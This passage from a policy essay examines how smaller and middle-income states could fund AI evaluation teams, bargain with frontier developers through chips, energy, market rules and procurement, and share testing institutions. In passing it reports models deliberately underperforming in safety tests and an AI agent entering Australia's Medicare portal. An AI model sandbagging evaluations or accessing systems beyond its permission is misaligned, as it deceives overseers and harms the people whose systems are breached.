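These sums are small for most national budgets but large for a science ministry. If a ministry had $50 million a year, the cheaper team would take almost 5% of its budget and the team paid at American rates 11%. The same ministry may also be paying for university laboratories and scholarships, in a country where most people are still offline; Okolo and Raji put internet access in low-income countries at 27% of the population. A finance minister could therefore refuse to pay for the team without underestimating the danger of AI.

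### Investigators and diplomats

Ten evaluators cannot fine a company or negotiate with one, so the government might also hire six investigators and lawyers for its regulator and two officials for international work. These eight people would add about $3.1 million a year at American staff costs, or $1 million at a third of those costs, before travel. These staff numbers are also assumptions, and a regulator that took a large developer to court would need many more lawyers.

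Two officials are a small staff for the existing negotiations. They would have to prepare for the UN Dialogue in Geneva and the next AI summit, respond to drafts from the groups behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and keep up with the international standards committee. The standards work is the most technical, so the ministry would probably have to borrow an evaluator, who would then have less time for testing.

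Large countries also have this problem. In IFP's full version of the American centre, sharing findings, working on international standards and dealing with industry would cost $10.2 million, three-quarters as much as monitoring the field and running evaluations. The minimal version would have little capacity to work with foreign partners. The centre's current budget is even lower than the minimal version's, so it is unlikely to provide much training to other countries.

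### The United Nations resolutions

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which linked AI governance to the digital divide and developing countries' capacities. On 1 July, it adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. China proposed the July resolution and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026). Wide support was easy to obtain because co-sponsors did not have to provide money, computers or training.

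A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in the same year. In July 2026 Cai and Guan were still asking the international community to create a "multilateral financing window", through which countries could jointly pay for capacity-building. The main difficulty for any such fund is sustaining it after the first round of donations. The International Atomic Energy Agency can employ inspectors for years because its members owe compulsory contributions. A fund that relied on voluntary donations could pay for a course or a set of computers, but it could hardly promise ten evaluators long-term jobs.

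The tools and training material that governments offered to share at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 can save a ministry some work, but the ministry still needs its own staff to adapt them.

### What donors supply

Most of the larger programmes focus on using AI, building it or doing research. The table combines examples from Okolo and from her chapter with Raji.

| Programme | Money or scale | What it supplies | Main purpose |
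|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese workshops in Shanghai and Beijing | Participants from more than 40 countries | Training and contacts | Use and development of AI |
| US stake in Cassava Technologies, alongside Google and Finnfund | $90 million | African-owned computing | Infrastructure |
| US partnership with Zipline | Up to $150 million, if African governments sign $400 million in contracts | AI-enabled delivery of medical supplies | Use of AI |
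| EU's Africa Initiative | €500.5 million, in 24 calls for proposals | Joint research | Research |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion, proposed | Support for new companies, infrastructure | Industry |
| Commonwealth AI Consortium | Led by Rwanda, with 11 other states as champions | Online courses, an academy, help for start-ups | Skills and innovation |
| AI Safety Asia | Civil servants in Asian countries | Basic knowledge for making AI policy | Governance |

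China also convenes a Group of Friends for capacity-building, where governments meet regularly. China's practical projects are mostly in farming and research. It has announced AI-powered agriculture projects in Kenya and Nigeria and a joint agricultural research centre with Brazil, and Indonesia has asked for its help with fish farming. These projects could be very useful to those countries, but they don't train officials to test frontier models.

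One proposal from China concerns oversight directly. The World Internet Conference wants evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies to become resources that more countries can use and maintain. That would save small teams much of the expensive work of building tests. But owners might be least willing to share the most useful tests, for fear of leaks.

American help has become unreliable. The government shut down its development agency, USAID, which had run most of its digital programmes abroad. Okolo mentions $15 million announced for AI capacity-building and another $33 million announced under a now-defunct partnership with technology companies, but the announcements don't prove that anyone received the money. The $15 million would pay for the ten-evaluator team at American prices for less than three years.

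The remaining American effort is mainly about exports. NIST (2026) lists shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among the aims of its testing centre. An executive order goes further and calls for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. Okolo objects that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for them to adopt. She would rather the United States paid to train local auditors and regulators and let them exchange knowledge with NIST.

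Development agencies in Britain, Canada, Germany and Sweden have made multi-year commitments to research centres, access to computing and digital governance. Okolo's comparison of the EU's €500.5 million with the small American sums exaggerates the gap, because the European money is for research partnerships in which AI is only one possible subject. Her larger point about steady funding is more convincing, since a university can plan around a grant that lasts beyond the next election.

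The proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund is by far the largest plan. It is intended to build infrastructure and reduce the risk of investing in young companies. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration behind it, which came out of an April 2025 summit in Rwanda. If the full amount were raised, a thousandth of it ($60 million) would pay for 25 of the cheaper evaluation teams for a year.

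Non-governmental organisations do more of the governance training. AI Safety Asia teaches civil servants the basics they need to write policies suited to their own countries. The Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024, studies AI policy and contributes to policymaking across Africa. Okolo and Raji consider it influential. Both organisations help officials negotiate and draft laws, but testing an advanced model takes different training and much more computing power.

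Private foundations have also spent tens of millions of dollars in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. Okolo reports that Mozilla, Luminate and the Gates Foundation have funded research, advocacy and new businesses, often where American government support was missing. A foundation can move faster than a ministry, but it cannot realistically pay the salaries of another country's regulators indefinitely.

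### Whose risks come first

Okolo and Raji think the problem begins before anyone designs a training course, when a few Western governments and large companies decide what AI governance is about. In their account, other countries then get an invitation to the sidelines of a meeting or a finished text to sign. The companies' models become the standard product even where their training data represent local languages and customs poorly.

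Training built around another country's priorities can leave out risks that matter at home. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 names four groups of risks: environmental harm, including electronic waste and data centres that endanger water supplies; failures of AI systems, such as bias; structural damage, such as unemployment; and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. An official trained entirely on the British institute's priorities, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, could learn to test a chatbot for bomb-making advice without learning to assess a plan for a data centre in a dry region.

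Taking part in negotiations doesn't guarantee influence either. None of the five Latin American states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention had signed it by July 2025. This is weak evidence that the text neglects their priorities, since only 16 countries had signed and governments delay signing treaties for many reasons.

Okolo and Raji are persuasive about who sets the agenda, but less so when they write as though the Global Majority had one set of priorities. A Nigerian AI bill in their own survey is a counterexample, since it contains nothing on sustainability or inclusive growth, both of which the OECD's AI principles cover. The governments of Nigeria, Fiji and Brazil have different reasons for wanting AI, and a national delegation may not speak for the people most exposed to AI's harms.

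The proposals focus more on lasting institutions than on short courses. Universities would open centres for AI policy, and governments would pay for fellowships and local think tanks. Regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta would give specialists somewhere to work and a route into international negotiations. Experienced policymakers would mentor new ones, and Global Majority countries would help develop shared resources in several languages.

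Okolo and Raji also want rotating leadership in international forums, clear measures of inclusion, and independent bodies to hear complaints when the process fails. Standards groups would have to consider places with poor internet connections. These reforms could change which problems negotiators discuss, and some cost little. But the forums' current leaders would have to give up some control, and Okolo and Raji don't explain why those leaders would agree.

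The financial proposals range from travel grants to "AI development bonds", which a specialised body would issue to fund research. Travel grants could start immediately. Bonds suit projects that eventually earn money, such as a data centre with paying customers. An evaluation team earns no revenue, so taxpayers or a donor would have to repay the lenders with interest. A grant would be much better for a government already deep in debt.

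### Training without access to the models

A trained team may still lack access to the models it has learned to test. IFP reports that even the American agency that protects critical infrastructure had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected organisations. Kenya could pay for excellent training and still have to wait behind many others for access.

Training is still useful, because the team could practise on open-weight models, check what a ministry is about to buy and judge whether a foreign institute's findings apply at home. Cai and Guan count evaluating models and regulating procurement among the abilities that would make inclusion real, rather than just a place on a list of signatories. A team with published results would also have a stronger claim to access later.

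Donors should choose the exercises carefully. A course that ends with a certificate and a demonstration of an unreleased model leaves participants with nothing to do when they get home. The time would be better spent attacking an open-weight model in their own languages, with software they can keep. Governments that host developers could also offer supervised access to those companies' models alongside the course. This would cost the governments little money but require the companies' consent and a good deal of trust.

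### Whether the ability lasts

Training people also makes it easier for them to leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. The estimate covers elite researchers, so it is a poor forecast for civil servants, but evaluators have skills that companies want. If 30% of a ten-person team left each year, only three or four of the original members would remain after three years, and most of the people trained in a single donor-funded round would be working for other employers.

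Some of the benefit of training staff remains when they leave. Britain's institute recruited people from OpenAI and Google, and some of its own staff may take their experience back to a company. Johannesburg, Lagos and Bangalore are becoming centres for AI work, so an evaluator who leaves the government might stay in the country or the region. A university centre can keep teaching after its founder leaves. The more a team writes down about its methods, the less it loses with each resignation, which is a reason to prefer Okolo and Raji's institutions to single workshops.

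A dependable donor matters just as much. Okolo wrote in January 2026 that AI Connect, a programme of the US State Department and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had held no events since November 2024. In July 2025 the department dismissed staff from its cyber and digital bureau, which left another programme's future unclear. Training under both programmes depended on the outcome of an American election.

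Attendance figures, such as the 40 countries at China's workshops, don't show whether anyone learned to do something new. A better measure would be whether a team could test a new model two years after the trainers left, using its own budget and mostly its own staff. Policy training needs a different test, perhaps whether officials changed a draft law or handled an incident better.

In one encouraging case, Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the country opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped to organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. The visit may have helped, but Australia was probably interested already, and it could pay its own staff. The same result is much harder to achieve in a country where the institute would close when the foreign grant ended.

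### Help from countries that sell AI

China and the United States both want other countries to use their technology, and both offer to help them govern it. A donor that sells models has little reason to train people to find flaws in them. An American course might focus on the weaknesses of DeepSeek, and a Chinese course on those of ChatGPT. Either course could be technically sound and still leave its graduates better at examining the rival country's models than the donor's.

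Okolo writes that China's offers still appeal to governments because China attaches fewer political conditions and is known for predictable funding and for finishing large projects quickly. She also worries that its infrastructure could come with a model of government that concentrates data in ministries and leaves little room for independent audits. She doesn't claim that every Chinese project does this, and she is writing to persuade Washington to compete. Still, a regulator that could not audit its own government's systems would be poorly placed to protect against the risks of anyone else's.

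Taking help from both sides reduces the danger. Malaysia has said it wants to work with both the United States and China, and its officials could compare what each teaches. Cai and Guan recommend clauses in cooperation agreements that prevent a supplier from locking a country in. Such a clause might let an evaluation team keep its data, publish results without the donor's approval and move its tests to another company's cloud. A government that badly needs the money may find it hard to insist on these terms.

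### Adoption before safety

Most donors prioritize funding for AI's benefits over funding for its oversight, and many recipients want them to. A clinic that cannot reliably get medicines can see the use of an AI-enabled delivery service, whereas a team that tests for rare disasters may never have a visible success. Governments that use little AI may also reasonably ask why they should pay to examine it.

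Some spending on AI adoption also builds the capacity to take part in governance. Engineers who run a data centre for a university can also run an open-weight model for an evaluator, and a ministry that buys AI for its hospitals has to learn to question a supplier. Okolo reports that African researchers already use DeepSeek because it is cheaper than the American alternatives. That use gives them some of the experience needed to test it. It would make little sense for a country without these skills to start by funding a separate safety institute.

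But despite the overlap, oversight won't happen unless someone pays for it. A data centre's owner will rent its chips to paying customers before lending them to a testing team, and a hospital project will hire people to make its system work but nobody to look for ways it could fail. A donor could reserve a small part of each project's budget for testing. One per cent of the $90 million American stake in Cassava, for example, would be $900,000, enough to employ seven people for a year at the lower staff costs assumed above. They could start by testing the models that the new computers are about to run.

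## Bargaining power without a frontier developer

A state can hire and train people who understand frontier models, but a developer in California doesn't have to listen to them. To influence that developer, the state needs something that the developer or the American government wants, such as chip-making machines, electricity, customers or engineers. The state can set conditions for supplying them or threaten to withhold them.

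In return, a state may want assured access to the best models for its companies and hospitals, or it may want safety measures, such as longer testing, a place for its evaluators or a limit on training. The US order of June 2026 barring foreign use of Anthropic's advanced models made access seem more urgent. The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Claude Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

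A state can rarely bargain with the same concession twice. If South Korea trades a steady supply of memory chips for access to models, it can't easily use that supply again to demand more testing.

| Source of power | Who has it | Who decides in practice | Main cost of using it | Use for AI safety so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | Companies, under national and American export rules | Lost sales, American retaliation | No public case |
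| Energy and sites | Gulf states | Governments and their companies; Washington for the chips | Lost investment | No public case |
| Market access | Mainly the EU | Legislators and regulators | Losing a model, a trade dispute | EU and South Korean AI laws |
| Government purchasing | Any state with a large budget | Ministries and local bodies | Higher prices, fewer suppliers | Japan's testing requirements |
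| Talent | Britain, Canada, India and others | The engineers themselves | Salaries, deterred investors | Recruitment by testing institutes |
| Trust of both leaders | Singapore, India, partly South Korea | The United States and China | Suspicion from both | Audits and shared principles, no limit on a developer |

### Chips and the machines that make them

The American industry depends on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and South Korean memory. Brookings points out that it also depends on optics, measuring instruments, wafers and other materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

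If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports until American developers accepted outside testing, the pressure would reach those developers only through a chain of other companies. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which supplies the cloud companies whose data centres OpenAI uses. The shortage would also hurt everyone else who buys advanced chips. Developers would feel it late, because TSMC's existing machines would keep running, as would the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist. South Korea could disrupt supply sooner by withholding memory, although Micron, one of the three large memory suppliers, is American.

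The United States also has some control over these exports, because its rules cover certain equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. It could retaliate too. Brookings expects that even a carefully worded effort by middle powers to organise might prompt licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts, trade measures on semiconductors and pressure through security alliances. Taiwan would risk the most, because it relies on American support against China.

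South Korea's experience gives an idea of what this power can achieve. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how American export controls, introduced in 2022 and tightened a year later, threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. Seoul negotiated waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories with American equipment without a licence for each shipment. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers. South Korea could hardly have broken with either China, which received more than half of its chip exports in 2024, or the United States, which it depends on for its defence. Its indispensable chip industry secured a temporary commercial exemption, which is much less than influence over how American companies train models.

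### Sites, electricity and the Emirati bargain

The Gulf states can offer land, energy and capital to developers that are short of all three. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the United Arab Emirates as its example of alignment, a strategy in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for access, security and lower costs. The Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. They gave up the aim of full technological independence and received American investment and advanced models.

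Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal, because it bargained from a strong position, but warns that an aligned state has little room to manoeuvre if its patron's priorities change. Such a state may have to accept the patron's standards and lose access to the rival's technology. In an early test, the June order applied to foreign nationals in general, so being a valued partner did not by itself protect Emirati users. Chatham House had recommended written agreements that guarantee access and specify when a partner may suspend it. Such an agreement would have given Abu Dhabi grounds to complain, though an American security order would probably have overridden it.

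The Emirates could refuse a new campus or, in an extreme case, cut the power to an existing one. Cutting the power would destroy the value of their own investment, and the developer would move its work to sites in the United States. A host has more to gain by asking for conditions before construction starts, when it can still withdraw without losing much. For instance, it could require space for independent evaluators or a power meter that a neutral party can read. Bahrain and the Emirates both signed the September Call for Control, but there is no public sign that either has attached such a condition to a data centre.

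Hosting data centres also makes a country a target. During the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

### Do European rules change the model?

The EU requires developers to meet binding safety duties in return for access to its market, and the European Commission can now enforce those duties with fines and, if necessary, the withdrawal of a model. People elsewhere benefit only if developers apply the same measures outside Europe, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent to comply with it, and then had no economic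 reason to run a weaker system in other countries.

Joel Christoph doubts that AI will follow the same pattern. In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, he argues that developers can split AI compliance by market. They can keep the model, which is the expensive part, the same everywhere and change only the documents around it. A company can then give European customers a full risk assessment and other customers the minimum that their own law requires.

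Iradukunda argued in 2025, however, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building and maintaining a different model for each market would cost a developer more than meeting the European standard once. Schwab and colleagues also summarise this argument.

The two views are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model, and that the EU could then influence practice everywhere if it specifies those changes early enough. The remaining dispute is over how many of the required measures involve changing the model itself. A review of the main kinds of measure suggests that some do and some do not.

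| What the EU might require | Can a developer confine it to Europe? | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A risk report to the AI Office | Easily | Nobody, unless someone shares it |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, if the same model is on sale elsewhere | Everyone, if the developer acts on the result |
| A filter that blocks dangerous requests | Yes, by switching it off in other regions | Possibly nobody |
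| Safety training that alters the parameters | Only by maintaining two versions | Probably all users |
| Protection of the parameters against theft | No, if all markets share them | Everyone |

Filters are a difficult case for Iradukunda. OpenAI could switch off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers for British testers, and it would be technically possible for a company to do the same for a whole region. The company might not want to, since an attack launched through an unfiltered model could still reach its home country. Christoph's argument is weakest on testing and security, because that work is done once for a model that everyone uses.

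Under either argument, developers can still release a model late in Europe or not at all, though the size of the EU's market makes that expensive. They would lose little revenue by doing the same in Chile or Kenya, so a strict law there could deprive the public of a useful product without changing what developers do in California.

Enforcement began only in August 2026, so it has provided little evidence yet. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written soon after the EU adopted the AI Act, could only predict whether the act would set a worldwide standard. Companies have had to make choices in the meantime. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a team at a frontier developer preparing its first safety report under the code. The team can write a report that only the AI Office can use, or one that regulators in other countries can also interpret and accept. He thinks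 the EU's real influence lies in making compliance the easiest option. If its guidance stays vague, each company will design its own reporting system, and these will be hard to unify later.

Smaller states might also use the EU's power over developers. Iradukunda suggests that a country could keep its own database of serious incidents, use the same categories of harm as the European code, and share the database with the EU's AI Office. For example, Kenya can't force OpenAI to explain an incident in Nairobi, but the Office can demand information from the company. However, Kenya would have to accept the EU's priorities and methods, and the Office may not have enough staff to pursue other countries' cases.

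### Government purchasing

Governments are customers as well as regulators, and a public buyer can set purchasing conditions without a new law if it already has the power to do so. According to Brookings, public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on services, works and supplies, around 13.6% of the bloc's economic output. Most of that goes on roads, medicines and cleaning, but even a thousandth of it would be €2 billion. Thousands of separate bodies spend the money, so a common condition works only if they all apply it.

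Schwab and colleagues, following Anton Leicht, distinguish two kinds of condition. The first specifies what evidence a supplier must provide, wherever it built the model. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI is an example. The second favours domestic suppliers, which Leicht regards as a first step towards harmful protectionism. None of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined uses the second kind.

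Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments each commit a fixed share of their purchasing in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open those contracts to one another's suppliers. Guaranteed orders would let companies borrow and invest before the market is large. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings thinks governments could use the security exceptions if they judge suppliers on security and performance as well as nationality.

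The proposal mainly aims to build an industry. Its criteria could include safety, but an order for hospital robots gives a buyer little influence over an American company's chatbot. A group of governments could do more for oversight by agreeing to require the same test results from any supplier of a general-purpose model. These governments would face delays and receive fewer offers, and their own staff might get worse software. Most developers could ignore the requirement if only one small country imposed it.

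### Engineers who can leave

A government cannot withhold its engineers the way it can withhold an export licence. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco doesn't work for the Canadian government, which can at most offer her a good job at home. The competition for researchers is also uneven. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* reports that nearly 70% of the world's top AI researchers are in the United States and China.

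Governments have more control over companies than over people. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Many in Britain took the sale as a compliment to the country's research at the time, but Chatham House now regards it as a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such sales. If governments do block them, founders and investors may go to a country where they can sell freely.

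Researchers can still put pressure on their own employers, and foreign governments can help them. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace the automation of AI development. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an advocate who came back from California with the impression that many staff at frontier developers want middle powers to act because they don't trust the American government to. This is one unnamed person's account, but it is consistent with the statement. Foreign governments would help these employees more by giving them a safe way to report problems abroad than by appealing to them to come home.

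### The trust of both leading countries

Tran's "technological swing states" are middle powers with real technical ability that have not fully committed to Washington or Beijing. The argument for their influence begins with the difficulty of inspecting AI models. Nobody can reliably tell from a large model's parameters why it produced an output, and different methods of explaining the same output can contradict each other. Companies and governments also keep much of what they know secret. Regulators therefore judge procedures instead, using audits, certificates and testing records, as they do with medicines. If the United States and China cannot check each other's models or promises, a third country whose procedures both trust can check them on their behalf.

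South Korea delays commitments that it could not reverse, and both leading countries have a reason not to push it towards the other. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects. Its strengths are in data governance, cybersecurity and standards, which it can adapt more easily than South Korea can move a chip factory. India tries to change what the discussion is about, and used the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi to shift it from security towards development and inclusion.

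These examples show influence over the language and procedures of AI governance. Industry groups have adopted Singapore's model framework as a template, but this has not led Beijing to accept a Singaporean certificate for an American model. India's emphasis on development may have made global agreements more attractive to poorer countries, but it didn't make those agreements stricter about frontier risks. Tran doesn't claim that a central position leads directly to leverage, or that the three governments planned all of this.

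Keeping the trust of both sides is becoming harder. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August says members cannot combine their commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target is China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan has joined in addition to Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, but Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to also cover a project involving only middle powers.

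### Leicht's case against steering development

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht advised AI safety campaigners to stop trying to influence frontier development through middle powers. The advice includes market rules, because a condition for selling in Europe in effect regulates development if a company can meet it only by building its models differently.

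He first argues that it doesn't work, because a developer can ask the American government to intervene when a European requirement becomes burdensome. He also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's Senate Bill 53 to justify the effort. Foreign regulation used to succeed when mid-level officials could negotiate it quietly, as with the GDPR. AI is now a prominent issue, and Washington watches anyone who tries to regulate American companies.

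Leicht also considers the attempt harmful. He argues that in the United States it makes safety measures look like a European import. In the campaigners' own countries, it means asking governments to use scarce influence for the whole world's benefit, which makes ministers less likely to trust the campaigners' advice on other issues. A joint threat by several middle powers wouldn't solve this, since each would have a strong incentive to make its own deal with Washington. Leicht grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he calls using it "economically suicidal".

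He wants campaigners to work on how AI is introduced in their own countries. Criminals may attack rich, poorly prepared populations first, so governments should invest in defences. A state without a frontier developer also can't tax the foreign company whose AI replaces its workers. And if AI spreads unevenly, countries that see a brief advantage, or fear losing one, may go to war. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* likewise describes adapting AI to government and the economy as the race that middle powers can still win.

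### How the replies hold up

Schwab and colleagues answer that middle powers already do what Leicht recommends, since most of their rules cover the use of AI rather than the training of models. That is true of the twenty jurisdictions, and it suggests that Leicht exaggerates how much influence governments waste on development. But he was writing mainly about campaigners, and the finding could even support him, because governments seem to have concluded for themselves that they can't reach the developers.

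A stronger objection is that good deployment policy can't stop every harm, as the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal showed. Leicht could reply that better defences might have kept the agent out.

Supporters of coalitions accept that single countries are weak. BetaKit reports that at a June meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, a policy adviser said nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the necessary chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to form a coalition that has them. ECFR wants the EU to start a club of middle powers for similar reasons, though its main aim is joint development.

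The Hindustan Times article proposes a partnership between India, France and Japan that could threaten to move to open-weight models or other chip designs if Washington restricted its models or chips. This threat might be credible in a negotiation over access. It would be poorly suited to a negotiation over safety, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

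Forethought recommends the opposite approach, in which democratic middle powers help the United States beat China and secure continued access in return. It admits that securing access is difficult, since it isn't clear what Britain could do if the United States refused. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a Carnegie and Stanford workshop, describes partners as increasingly important buyers and suppliers. It also argues that the American lead gives Washington only a narrow and probably shrinking window to influence how AI spreads. A helpful ally may therefore get better terms than a hostile one, but it will find it awkward to ask the United States to slow down while helping it beat China.

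In *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), Leicht still considers leverage and access agreements the best option for American allies, but because of the June order he no longer expects them to work in every case. Washington acted for domestic reasons and gave little thought to its allies, so their value to the American economy did not protect them. He has since told Tom Reed in an interview that a group of democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a different proposal of his, to connect European industry more closely with American developers, because she thinks it would deepen Europe's dependence.

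None of this contradicts his main point about safety. In September he and Scott Singer wrote that slowing frontier development would require companies to agree on a standard and a way of checking it, and the American government to support them. Trump has shown no interest. China's foreign ministry has dismissed the idea as fearmongering, although Singer thinks its position could change if Chinese developers see serious risks in their own models. Other countries would have a role only once the arrangement became international.

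Leicht is convincing about threats, because no middle power has shown that it can force an American developer to accept a limit the developer strongly opposes, and trying would be expensive. He is less convincing about influence that developers welcome. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no power over OpenAI, but the company gives it unreleased models and learns about dangerous behaviour from its tests. Leicht and Singer also consider better verification tools essential to any slowdown, and a laboratory in Melbourne or Helsinki can work on those without making threats.

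### Planning for different futures

How much this power is worth depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment consider two uncertainties, which are how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. They combine these into four possible worlds, named Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

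In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. More compute brings big improvements, and developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. American export controls hold, so China falls further behind. The United States then has the means and a reason to keep its best models to itself. Another country's best chance may be to supply something the Americans need.

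If the gap between the leading American models and the alternatives is small, a country can still use something nearly as good when the US government cuts off its access. Britain's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is modest unless progress becomes very fast. A small gap makes access easier but oversight harder, because commitments from two or three American companies would then cover less of the danger.

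Winter-Levy and colleagues think that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. But the leverage it gives may not last. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. On that view, a country with leverage should use it early.

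By contrast, Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their chips and machines to pressure other states, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It says mutual dependence should instead give both sides a reason for restraint. Under its proposed strategy, "modular sovereignty", middle powers would keep independent capacity in the most important layers of the technology and accept dependence in the rest. Japan's Noetra project shows how much dependence would remain. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and will develop models for robots and industry, but its planned computing cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

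Carnegie, Brookings, Chatham House and Tran use different terms, but they all regard full independence as unrealistic for a single middle power and look for something that gives others a reason not to ignore the country. They also value the ability to change course, whether through several suppliers, portable software or delayed commitments. Chatham House advises even closely aligned states to keep enough experts at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. Those experts are also the first thing a state needs for oversight.

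They focus mainly on a country's freedom of action, and only Tran gives much attention to how AI is governed. None of them works out what a state should ask for if it wants safer models. The most promising requests are probably those that require little of the United States, such as a place for foreign evaluators or a direct warning when an American AI agent enters another country's systems. South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could raise these while negotiating a supply contract or a new data centre, without threatening to stop anything.

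## Shared institutions and the question of membership

If South Korea or the United Arab Emirates won a place for an evaluator at an American developer, the evaluator's findings could also help governments without one. How much they help depends on what those governments are prepared to share. A state can read the same scientific reports as others, borrow another institute's test methods or join a test. It can also leave a whole area of testing to a partner, fund an institute with its neighbours, or let an international body act for it. These arrangements give a state capacity it could not afford alone, but it usually gives up some control over how that capacity is used.

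### Reports that any government can read

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. About a hundred experts write it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from representatives of about thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. It cites evidence that some models have begun to underperform deliberately in safety tests, as the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes.

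The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. It dates from August 2025, like the Global Dialogue.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 100 experts, plus advisers whom governments and international organisations nominate | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two of any nationality, whom the General Assembly appoints |
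| Mandate | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI, without prescribing policy |
| Recent work | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; first thematic brief, September 2026 |
| Unpublished evidence | No right to demand it | No right to demand it |

The Panel has the better claim to speak to every government, because all UN members have a vote on who sits on it. A minister in Fiji can cite the Panel without having to explain why she trusts the International AI Safety Report, which began at a British summit. That report has a narrower subject and more authors, so it can cover frontier models in more detail.

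Both groups mainly synthesise existing research, so they usually learn about a model's abilities when everyone else does. The February edition, for example, appeared before Britain's findings on Claude Mythos Preview. Developers could brief either group in confidence, but the experts would then have to publish conclusions that readers couldn't check.

### Borrowing test methods

A state with a few evaluators can save months by using methods others have already tried. The main forum for sharing such methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India are not members.

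The network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects a closer focus on the science of measurement, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The members could cooperate on measurement without first agreeing how dangerous AI is.

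Their February 2026 consensus is accordingly about method. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents it as practices for automated evaluations, in which software marks a model's answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and, depending on that purpose, estimate either the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the result is. They should check records of what the model did, even when money is short, and consider how it behaves in other languages and cultures. They should also describe each evaluation separately and write the main findings so that a policymaker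 can understand them.

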